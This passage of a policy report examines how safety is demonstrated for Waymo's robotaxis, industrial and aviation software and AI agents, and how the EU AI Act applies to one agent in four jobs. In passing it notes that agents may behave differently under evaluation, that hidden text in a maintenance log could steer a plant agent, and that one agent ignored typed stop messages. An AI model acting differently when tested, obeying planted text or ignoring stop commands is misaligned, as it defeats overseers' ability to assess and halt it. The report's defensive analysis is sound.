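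The city still doesn't know where the stops occurred or how long each one lasted. At a hearing on 9 January, Waymo claimed that even the total number of stops was confidential and said its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo voluntarily released the total three weeks later.

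An earlier case shows how withholding information can harm a company. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over to reach a safe stop and dragged her about 20 feet, which made her injuries worse. Three weeks later, California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, according to the DMV, the company had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise later admitted filing a false report to federal investigators, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

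A regulator can also withdraw part of a permission. Waymo restricted its own freeway driving in spring 2026, after cars entered construction zones. It recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA (2026). In November, three cars entered an active closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV banned Waymo from all California freeways on 11 November. At the end of the month, Waymo issued two recalls of all 4,488 of its vehicles, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over cars that didn't stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

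The ban works even if nobody yet understands the fault. It also leaves the city service running, so the DMV doesn't have to choose between tolerating the danger and closing the company down. Waymo, which has the data, must show that its corrections work before it can return.

### How often Waymo's cars crash

Waymo's latest safety analysis covers 271 million driverless miles in five cities up to June 2026. Compared with average human drivers over the same distance, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, and 82% fewer injury crashes of any severity, regardless of fault. The human benchmark uses police reports from the same cities, filtered by vehicle type, road type and area, a company researcher told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (*Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*, 2026). Waymo focuses on injuries because its cars record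 every contact, while people often don't report minor bumps.

The 95% figure is based on very few crashes. Waymo counts 55 fewer than expected, which implies that about 58 were expected and three happened. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99% through chance alone, though even 85% would be a large improvement.

Two other comparisons don't depend on Waymo's own benchmark in the same way.

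| Measure | Researchers | Driverless miles | Human baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes | Waymo | 271 million | Filtered police reports | 82% lower |
| Crashes a person would typically report to police | Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) | About 50 million | Human driving in the same areas and years | 68% lower |
| Insurance claims for injuries | Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re | 25.3 million | All drivers, adjusted by postcode | 92% lower |

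IIHS, a research body that insurers fund, is the most independent of the three. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The result depends on which crashes its researchers judged an ordinary driver would have reported, and they kept only 22% of the 736 reported crashes of automated vehicles. If they had kept twice as many of Waymo's, its rate would have been 37% lower than the human rate instead of 68%. Results also varied by city, from 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

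Some critics object that the human baseline includes old cars and that the comparison mostly shows the benefit of automatic braking. The insurance study partly answers them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's injury claims were still 90% lower than those for the latest generation of human-driven cars. Distracted drivers belong in the baseline because a robotaxi can replace them.

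Quartz (2026) reports another objection, that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The crash record is therefore weak evidence about freeways, where the cars later entered closed lanes. According to Infobae, Koopman also complains that safety dashboards can understate unusual situations and traffic jams. The school bus and power cut incidents support his complaint, because a comparison of crash rates would include neither the illegal passes nor the late ambulance.

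IIHS's president, David Harkey, says the current reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies don't have to report their mileage. Waymo does so voluntarily, but outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. Crash counts alone are no substitute for those rates. Federal records list 797 crashes involving Waymo's cars in six months, but they count any physical contact with a vehicle, person or property as a crash.

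Taken together, the studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on the city streets where they operate.

### Why it takes 275 million miles

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so comparing them takes far more driving. RAND researchers made the best-known calculation in 2016. They used the American death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate λ per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is

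P = e^(−λm).

As with the error-free prescription reviews in Utah, 95% confidence that the rate is no worse than λ requires enough miles without a death to bring this chance down to 5%. Solving for m gives

m = −ln(0.05) / λ = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A death doesn't make the demonstration impossible, but it lengthens it.

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
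| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

The human rate has since varied between about 1.1 and 1.4, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). Using the paper's figure for 2022, 1.34, would reduce the first distance to 224 million miles.

Waymo's 271 million miles are close to the target in the first row, but that target applies only if nobody died in a crash involving its cars. This includes crashes that another driver caused, because the national rate for human drivers counts those deaths too. That rate also covers rural roads and freeways, so a fairer target for a city taxi would be based on deaths on city streets.

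Software changes create a harder problem. Waymo's total grew by about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. At that pace, one software version would need about 16 months to cover 275 million miles, but Waymo replaced the August 2025 release within three months. The cars' driving record before that release did not indicate that they would start passing school buses. Waymo needs other evidence that each new version is at least as safe as the last.

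### What a safety case would have to show

A safety case can supply that reason by breaking "safe enough" into claims that somebody can test before each release. Waymo's incidents suggest three.

| Claim | Useful evidence | Assumption that proved wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The car stays stopped until a school bus turns off its signals | Simulations and recorded encounters, repeated for every release | Remote agents recognise an active school bus |
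| A car that needs help doesn't block the road for long | A test of remote assistance at peak demand | Only a few cars need help at once |
| The car stays out of closed freeway lanes | Tests with many arrangements of cones, signs and police vehicles | The June update had solved the problem |

The right-hand column is the most useful part for a regulator. The regulator can ask how many simultaneous questions the remote service can answer within 30 seconds, and set the fleet size accordingly. It can then make each answer a condition of the permit.

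But a company writes its own safety case and may test mainly the situations it has already thought of. Waymo introduced fixes for school buses and for construction zones, and more incidents followed both times. An independent evaluator should therefore choose some of the tests, and the company shouldn't see those tests in advance.

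## Safety-critical use: industrial control and aviation

Engineers who design chemical plants and airliners must decide in advance how often a dangerous failure may happen, and they state that risk tolerance as a number. Waymo, by contrast, learned how often its cars crash after putting them on the road, and Utah set no figure for Doctronic's agent. A stated number lets anyone work out how much evidence is needed to show that a system meets it, but for complex software that is usually more than anyone can collect.

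### Integrity levels and the aviation target

The main industrial standard for functional safety is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. IEC (2022) defines functional safety as the part of safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. A valve that closes automatically when pressure gets too high is an example, but a blast wall isn't. Ladkin (2011) writes in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* that the standard covers roughly everything except avionics and medical equipment. Before it appeared in the late 1990s, engineers mostly tried to find and fix everything that could go dangerously wrong. Under the standard, they estimate the risk and reduce it until it is acceptable.

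It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For equipment that works continuously, each level limits the number of dangerous failures per hour. For equipment that has to act once a year or less, such as an emergency shutdown, each level limits the chance of failure each time the equipment is needed (a "demand"). Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* lists both sets of limits.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Chance of failure per demand |
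|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Engineers choose a safety integrity level (SIL) by working backwards from the accident rate that the owner will tolerate. Suppose a chemical reactor overheats dangerously once every ten years, and its owner tolerates one explosion in 10,000 years. The automatic shutdown may then fail at most once in 1,000 demands, so it has to meet SIL 3.

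Aviation's best-known target is stricter. Each type of failure that would cause a catastrophe, such as the loss of the aircraft, should happen less than once in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). European and American guidance derives the figure from past accidents. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system faults caused about a tenth of these. Dividing that tenth among an assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures leaves 10⁻⁹ for each. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of one such failure.

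They also note that the target excludes software faults. For software, aviation authorities instead expect developers to follow a prescribed process, which is more demanding when failure would have worse consequences. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) summed up this position unkindly, saying that regulators require a very low failure rate that nobody can prove, so they accept some other, insufficient method. They admit that some people called this a caricature.

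### Why testing takes 340,000 years

The calculation is the same as for deaths per mile on the road, with hours in place of miles. For 95% confidence that dangerous failures happen no more than λ times per hour, the test has to run without one for this many hours:

t = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3/λ.

At 10⁻⁹ per hour, that means 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one unit running continuously. The table applies the same rule to the loosest limit of each integrity level. For equipment that acts on demand, it gives the number of simulated emergencies instead of hours.

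| Target | Continuous use: hours without a failure | On demand: emergencies without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 300,000 (34 years) | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 3 million (340 years) | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 30 million (3,400 years) | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 300 million (34,000 years) | 30,000 |
| Aviation, 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion (340,000 years) | Not applicable |

Testing more copies of a system in parallel saves time, but not enough to make it practical to measure very low failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. They thought few projects could afford to test more than ten copies.

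Developers can also fix each fault as it appears and estimate how much the software has improved. This works for modest reliability targets, but the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the software less. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, that estimate was much longer, and total testing time was 70 times the new estimate. A fix can also introduce a new fault, as Waymo's update did with school buses, and the only direct way to rule that out is another long test.

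A shorter test without failures proves surprisingly little. If someone starts with no other evidence and sees t₀ hours without a failure, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of a further t hours without one at

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 99% chance of running another ten hours without one, but only a 50% chance of running another 1,000. The developer's record doesn't provide enough assurance either. By a similar calculation, a company whose last ten products all met the target has an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it with the next, and the remaining 1 in 12 chance of missing it is far too high for a flight control system.

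These papers are more than thirty years old, and not everyone accepts their bleak conclusion. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though he doubts that doing so is practical in every case. He also argues that engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the final safety checks at SIL 4, but also recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

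In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini say they never meant to set one fixed limit for all systems. Faster computers have made much longer simulated tests practical, but engineers then have to trust the simulator and the program that checks the results. Targets have also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor had to fail less than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for Sizewell B, an earlier plant.

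An agent built on a language model is harder to test than the software in these papers. The formula assumes that the test resembles real use, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that such agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. As with Waymo's software, testing also has to start again after every update from the supplier. The agents are also far from the reliability that safety-critical use requires, since METR doesn't even publish the length of task that they complete 99% of the time.

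### A simple system that can overrule the complex one

Engineers deal with this by making safety depend on a second, much simpler system that can override the complex one. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* quotes the definition in IEC 61508, which lists a plant's control system separately from its safety-related systems. In the reactor, the control system adjusts heating and cooling all day to make a good product. The safety function only compares the temperature with a limit and cuts off the supply of chemicals if the temperature is above that limit.

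The safety function is far easier to prove than a continuous controller. It makes a single comparison, which engineers can check completely, and it seldom has to act, so the right-hand column of the table applies. Demonstrating SIL 3 takes about 3,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, or three weeks of testing at ten minutes each. A continuous controller would need 3,400 years of testing to demonstrate the same level. The simulated emergencies must be realistic, though, and include failures such as a valve that sticks after a year without moving.

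All this depends on the two systems failing independently. Butler and Finelli show that this assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose three versions of a program each fail once in 10,000 hours, and the system acts on their majority vote. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. If they actually fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably still show no joint failure, and engineers assuming independence would underestimate the rate of joint failure by a factor of more than 300.

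John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so programmers who never met tend to make mistakes on the same ones.

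A second language model that checks the first is therefore no substitute for an independent safety function. It may catch many errors, which is why some of the IBM developers used one, but an ambiguous maintenance note could mislead both models. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Approval by several agents offers less protection if they all run on the same model. A good safety function works differently from the system it guards and has its own sensor and valve, because if both systems relied on the same broken thermometer, neither would detect that the reactor was overheating.

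The safety function also needs a safe state to switch to. A reactor can usually shut down, but an airliner can't stop in mid-air, so its backup has to be a simpler flight controller or pilots who are ready to take over.

### What the cyber agencies advise

Nine agencies from seven countries, including the American cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The voluntary guidance states that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings, because they are not reliable enough and can invent plausible but false information.

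The agencies accept some uses of AI in plants, such as predictive models trained on sensor data to detect early signs of a fault or estimate when a machine will need maintenance. They place language models mostly in a company's business network, where the models may work on data exported from the plant. The plant should send that data out without giving the AI system persistent inbound access. The agencies also want operators to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a person involved, because problems can escalate before anyone notices and the AI may respond too slowly. If the AI fails, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual control.

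CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills needed for manual control, and recommend training them to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses. They also warn that false alarms distract operators and may cause further mistakes.

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published broader guidance on agents. They advise every organisation, including those that run infrastructure, to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They say that until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should expect agents to behave unexpectedly and should prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency. For a plant, this would mean that production can continue without the agent, operators can restore the previous settings, and a mistake affects at most one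 reactor. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

The two documents are compatible, and the later one refers readers to the earlier one for governance in plants. A predictive model that reports a worn bearing fits both. An agent that sets a reactor's temperature is hard to call low-risk, so the May guidance would seem to exclude it. Singapore's framework, by contrast, lets a company accept the risk that remains after its controls. Neither set of agencies defines low risk numerically. A safety engineer would want a numerical definition, because the same agent may be low-risk in a plant with a proven shutdown system and dangerous in a plant without one. Some infrastructure is also subject to duties under the EU AI Act.

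### How aviation regulators sort AI

In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI into three levels by how much authority it has. The flight examples below are illustrative.

| Level | Role of the AI | Possible use on a flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists a person, who decides | Suggests an airport for a diversion |
| 2 | Works in a team with a person, and may carry out some decisions under oversight | Sets up the new route while the pilot supervises |
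| 3 | Decides and acts largely by itself, in some cases with no possibility of override | Lands the aircraft after the pilots lose consciousness |

The guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2. In November 2025, EASA followed it with a first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI in aviation.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has no such scale in its 2024 roadmap for AI safety. The roadmap separates AI that stops learning before it enters service from AI that continues to learn in use. This distinction matters for proving safety because test results apply only to the version tested, and AI that continues to learn can change after testing. The FAA plans to gain experience with lower-risk applications first.

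Neither regulator objects in principle to giving software authority. In 2020 the FAA certified Garmin's Autoland, which lands a small aircraft by itself in an emergency, but Autoland uses conventional software. Machine-learned software with the same authority would be much harder to certify, because nobody can trace its behaviour line by line to a requirement.

### An agent in a chemical plant

Suppose the owner wants an agent to improve the reactor's output. A conventional controller adjusts the cooling to keep the reactor at its setpoint, or target temperature, of 174 °C. If the temperature reaches 195 °C, the shutdown system stops the supply of chemicals. The owner could divide the agent's permissions as follows.

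| Permission | What the agent may do | What enforces the limit | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend | Suggest a new setpoint to the operator | The agent gets a copy of the plant's data and has no connection back | The operator accepts bad advice |
| Change within limits | Choose a setpoint from 170 to 180 °C, and move it by at most 2 °C an hour | The controller rejects anything else, and returns to 174 °C if it stops hearing from the agent | A permitted setpoint is wrong for today's conditions |
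| No access | Nothing at all in the shutdown system | The system has separate sensors, logic and valves, and an engineer can change its limit only on site, with a key | The agent causes more emergencies than the owner planned for |

The first permission fits CISA's advice well. The second requires a connection into the plant's network that an attacker could also use, so the owner gives up some network protection as well as the operator's approval. A small conventional program at the boundary could restore much of that protection by accepting one number every ten minutes and discarding everything else. Text hidden in a maintenance log might still lead the agent to choose 180 °C, but it couldn't make the agent open a valve.

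Fixed limits protect the reactor only if every permitted setting is safe in all conditions. A cooling system that easily handles 180 °C in winter may barely handle it in a heatwave. If the agent may also change how fast chemicals flow in, the highest temperature and the fastest flow could each be safe alone but together produce more heat than the cooling can remove, so the owner would have to limit the combination as well.

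Having a shutdown system also does not justify letting the agent be careless, because the expected frequency of explosions is the frequency of dangerous overheating multiplied by the chance that the shutdown fails. The table uses the weakest shutdown that each level allows.

| The reactor overheats dangerously | Explosions with a SIL 2 shutdown | Explosions with a SIL 3 shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Once in ten years | One in 1,000 years | One in 10,000 years |
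| Once a year | One in 100 years | One in 1,000 years |

If the agent raises the frequency of overheating from once in ten years to once a year, explosions become ten times as likely, even though the shutdown system has not changed. The owner would then need a SIL 4 shutdown or another independent layer of protection, such as a relief valve, to get back to one explosion in 10,000 years.

The owner also can't quickly show that the agent is good enough. By the 3/λ rule, the agent would have to run the reactor for 30 years without an overheating to give 95% confidence that overheatings happen no more than once every ten years on average. A company with 30 similar reactors could collect that evidence in a year if it didn't change the model. An owner with one reactor could leave the agent at the first permission for a few years and compare its suggestions with what the operators did. That would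 reveal gross errors, but not what happens when the agent acts on its own suggestions.

### Should agents do more?

The argument for wider use is that these targets are stricter for machines than for the people they would replace. Littlewood and Strigini themselves made a version of this argument in 1993, noting that surgeons make mistakes fairly often, so a robot of only moderate reliability could reduce the risk to patients. The same could be true of a plant. If tired operators let the reactor overheat once a year and an agent would do so once every three years, refusing the agent means accepting three times as many emergencies. Waymo's mileage record suggests that such gains are possible, at least in driving.

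This is a good argument for letting an agent adjust the setpoint, where it takes over a person's work and a mistake leads to a shutdown. The agencies' low-risk rule seems too strict for that job if the plant has a proven, independent shutdown system. The argument fails for the shutdown system itself, because the agent would replace a simple device that engineers can test in three weeks, and nobody could show within a lifetime that the agent was as good.

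A comparison with average operators also leaves out the risk of many plants using the same agent. As in Waymo's fleet, a faulty update or a successful attack could affect all of them in the same week. The owner can reduce this risk by updating one reactor at a time.

Regulators could also accept a looser target for a new system, at least at first. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini treat this as a legitimate choice if the authorities make it openly, as a political decision about acceptable risk, and don't overstate the technical evidence to justify it. For the reactor, the authorities should then tell the people who live near the plant the figure and give them a say in whether one explosion in 1,000 years is acceptable.

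## The EU AI Act applied to one agent in four settings

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bases its duties on the purpose of an AI system, so the same agent can be nearly unregulated in one job and heavily regulated in another. Industrial and aviation safety rules instead start from a tolerable failure rate, which the Act does not set.

National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* summarises the Act's four risk classes. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. For chatbots and systems that generate content, it mainly requires disclosure that AI is involved. Most other systems are classed as minimal risk and carry hardly any duties. Agents have no class of their own. The duties fall on the provider, which makes a system available under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority.

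Suppose a software company sells an agent that reads text, searches files, sends messages and operates other programs, and four customers each use it for a different job.

| Job | What decides | Result | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a private inbox | Articles 2(10) and 3(4); no entry in Annex III | Not high-risk, and the owner is exempt | Never |
| Rank job applicants | Article 6(2) and Annex III, point 4(a) | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
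| Prioritise emergency patients | Article 6(2) and Annex III, point 5(d); often also Article 6(1) and Annex I | High-risk | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 under Annex I alone |
| Act as a safety component in an electricity network | Article 6(2) and Annex III, point 2 | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |

Annex III lists sensitive uses. Annex I lists product safety laws, and an AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment.

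### The private inbox

Article 3(4) excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities from the definition of a deployer, and Article 2(10) exempts them from a deployer's duties. Summer Yue would have had no obligations under the Act for using an agent to sort her private email in Europe. Other laws, such as those on computer misuse, would still have applied.

The exemption doesn't extend to the provider. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that offers an agent on the EU market has the same transparency duties whether or not it charges for the agent, and wherever it is based. Article 50(1) requires the company to design the agent so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The law firm Greenberg Traurig interprets the draft guidelines as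 covering agents that act on a user's behalf (*Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*). A stranger who exchanges messages with the inbox agent should therefore learn that it is AI.

Article 50(2) also requires the provider to mark generated text in a form that software can detect. An open-source licence does not remove either duty. The bans in Article 5 apply to the provider too. The company behind the underlying model must separately document it and, for the most capable models, assess and reduce serious risks.

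These rules mainly address deception and the dangers of powerful models. They don't require an email agent to start with read-only access or to have a stop control that works without the model, the measures that would have helped Yue.

The exemption also ends when the use becomes professional. A freelancer who lets the same agent answer clients is a deployer. If an employee uses it under the employer's instructions, the employer is the deployer. Sorting business email is still not high-risk, so being a deployer adds little beyond a duty to support staff in learning about AI.

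### Ranking job applicants

Annex III covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications and evaluate candidates. Article 6(3) can exempt a listed system that only does a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has finished, looks for deviations from earlier decisions, or prepares for somebody else's assessment. An agent that converts CVs to one format might qualify. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) advises reading these exceptions narrowly, and none of them applies to a system that profiles people. Ranking applicants normally involves profiling, because the agent evaluates how well each person is likely to do the job.

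The agent remains high-risk even if a recruiter approves its ranking. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, not as a reason to exclude them from the class. By contrast, a doctor's independent review can help keep medical software outside American device law.

Dividing the work among several agents doesn't help either. If one agent extracts qualifications, another scores them and a third sorts the scores, the European Commission would assess all three as a single system. This closes a loophole, because each step could look like a clerical task on its own.

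### Emergency patients and the electricity network

Annex III lists emergency patient triage and the classification of emergency calls as high-risk uses. A triage agent will often also be a medical device, and EU device law requires an outside assessment for most software that informs treatment decisions. A triage agent that needs this assessment is high-risk under Annex I as well.

In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Medical devices stayed in Section A of Annex I, where the AI Act's requirements apply directly. Only machinery moved to Section B, where the requirements take effect through the sector's own law. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal or better protection, so that it can limit duplicate requirements. A device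 that falls under both annexes goes through one assessment procedure, under device law. The Omnibus contains no exception to the dates for such a device, so its provider should plan for December 2027.

In electricity supply, whether an agent is high-risk depends on whether it is a safety component. The European Parliament and Council changed that definition too. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. An agent that disconnects an overloaded line qualifies, but one that forecasts demand so that a utility can buy cheaper power probably doesn't. An agent that reroutes power to save money is harder to classify, because the new text excludes systems used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. If a bad routing decision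 could overload a line, the provider should assume that the agent is high-risk.

Annex III's list of high-risk uses is exhaustive and doesn't include chemical plants. The agent that adjusts a reactor's temperature could therefore be high-risk only through a product law in Annex I, such as the one on pressure equipment, even if its mistakes were as dangerous as those of an agent on the power grid.

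The Act lets a provider sell an agent built on a language model for safety decisions in industrial settings if it meets the requirements, although CISA and its partners advise against this use. Article 43 lets providers assess their own compliance for electricity and recruitment agents, and for triage agents that aren't medical devices. Authorities can demand the documents later, but the Act doesn't require an outside expert to test the grid agent before it goes into service.

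### What the provider and deployer must do

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, then reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds it has set in advance. Utah's agreement with Doctronic lacked such a threshold. But the Act doesn't set the threshold itself, so a triage provider could accept one missed emergency in 1,000 patients or one in 10,000, as long as it could defend the choice.

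Articles 12 and 19 cover logs. The system must record events automatically so that people can trace its operation and spot dangerous situations. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. By default, OpenClaw writes logs to a folder that empties on restart, which would not meet these requirements.

The deployer's main duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must:

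- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities if it may pose a serious risk
- inform employees before it uses a high-risk system at work, and inform people about whom the system makes or helps to make decisions.

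A rejected applicant can also ask the employer to explain the agent's role in the decision, under Article 86. Article 27 requires a public hospital to assess its triage agent's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The article doesn't require this of most private employers, and it exempts electricity networks.

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. "Irreversible" could exclude a blackout that engineers fix the same day, though the incident would still be reportable if it killed or seriously injured somebody. A deployer that notices a serious incident must tell the provider immediately. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights law, because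 device law has its own reporting system for injuries.

Under the Omnibus, if one company makes both an agent and its underlying model, the EU's AI Office now generally supervises the agent and receives its incident reports. National authorities remain responsible for medical devices and electricity networks. A single general-purpose agent could therefore have different supervisors for its use in recruitment and in electricity networks.

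### What Article 14 asks of the overseer

Article 14 mostly requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, with measures that suit its risks, autonomy and setting. The provider builds some measures into the product and can specify others for the deployer to carry out. The table lists possible ways to meet the article's requirements in the three high-risk jobs.

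| The overseer must be able to | Job applicants | Emergency patients | Electricity network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the agent's abilities and limits, and notice faults | The recruiter knows that tests covered office jobs but not apprenticeships | The nurse knows that the agent reads the notes but can't see the patient | The operator knows which equipment failures the tests left out |
| Stay aware of automation bias | The recruiter reads some applications before seeing their rank | The nurse chooses a priority before seeing the agent's | The operator checks a separate measurement |
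| Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows that a score of 80 isn't an 80% chance of success | The nurse can tell "not urgent" from "not enough information" | The operator can tell a forecast from a live reading |
| Ignore, override or reverse the output | The recruiter invites someone whom the agent ranked last | The nurse moves a patient up at once | The operator cancels a switching command |
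| Intervene, or stop the agent in a safe state | Applications wait in order of arrival | Staff go back to manual triage | Conventional protection takes over |

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. An agent may disconnect a line by itself if operators can monitor it and intervene. (For job applicants, data protection law also restricts decisions that software takes alone.)

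The safe-state requirement is the strictest part for an agent. Yue's typed stop messages would fail it because they relied on the agent to obey. Switching off a grid agent isn't enough either if nothing else protects the line, so the provider has to know before the sale what will protect it once the agent is off.

Article 14 does less to protect the nurse's attention. A provider can train her about automation bias and display a warning, but the article sets no limit on how many patients she may have to check in an hour. These provisions also don't establish whether people in her position actually catch errors.

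### How a customer becomes the provider

The company that sells the agent can't avoid the high-risk class just by calling its product general-purpose. In its draft, the European Commission treats a broadly marketed system as intended for high-risk uses too, unless its provider consistently excludes them. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the company's advertisements show the agent choosing between applicants.

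Suppose the company does exclude recruitment, clearly and everywhere. An employer then connects the agent to its applicant database, writes instructions for scoring candidates and starts using it. Under Article 25(1), the employer has changed the agent's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, so the employer becomes the provider. It needs a risk management system, technical documentation, a conformity assessment and an entry in the EU database, and it still has the deployer's duties. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

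The original provider normally has to help the employer. The Omnibus specifies that this includes documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly stated that nobody may turn its agent into a high-risk system. The employer then takes on the heaviest duties with the least information about the product. Model makers must also document their models for companies that build on them, which may help a little, but that documentation does not describe the finished agent.

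This division is fair to a seller that never wanted its agent used for hiring. It also gives every seller a reason to exclude high-risk uses on paper. Authorities should check whether sellers that do this still profit from customers who ignore the exclusion.

A provider that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The lower figure applies to small companies and, since the Omnibus, to somewhat larger ones known as small mid-caps. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would pay at most €3 million.

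It is still unclear how much an employer must do before it has changed the agent's purpose. Connecting a database and writing a scoring guide seems to be enough. A manager who pastes 12 CVs into a chat on a single occasion and asks for the best three is a harder case. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

### The later dates

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and a year later for products under Annex I. The European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The transparency duties still applied from 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks.

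Until December 2027, an employer can use an agent to rank applicants without meeting any of the AI Act's high-risk duties, but discrimination and data protection law already apply.

If a provider has put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply to it only after a significant change in its design. This exemption also covers later copies of the same system, so a company could launch a grid agent in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years without having to comply. But agents rarely stay unchanged for long, and a new underlying model could well count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a public hospital's triage agent, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

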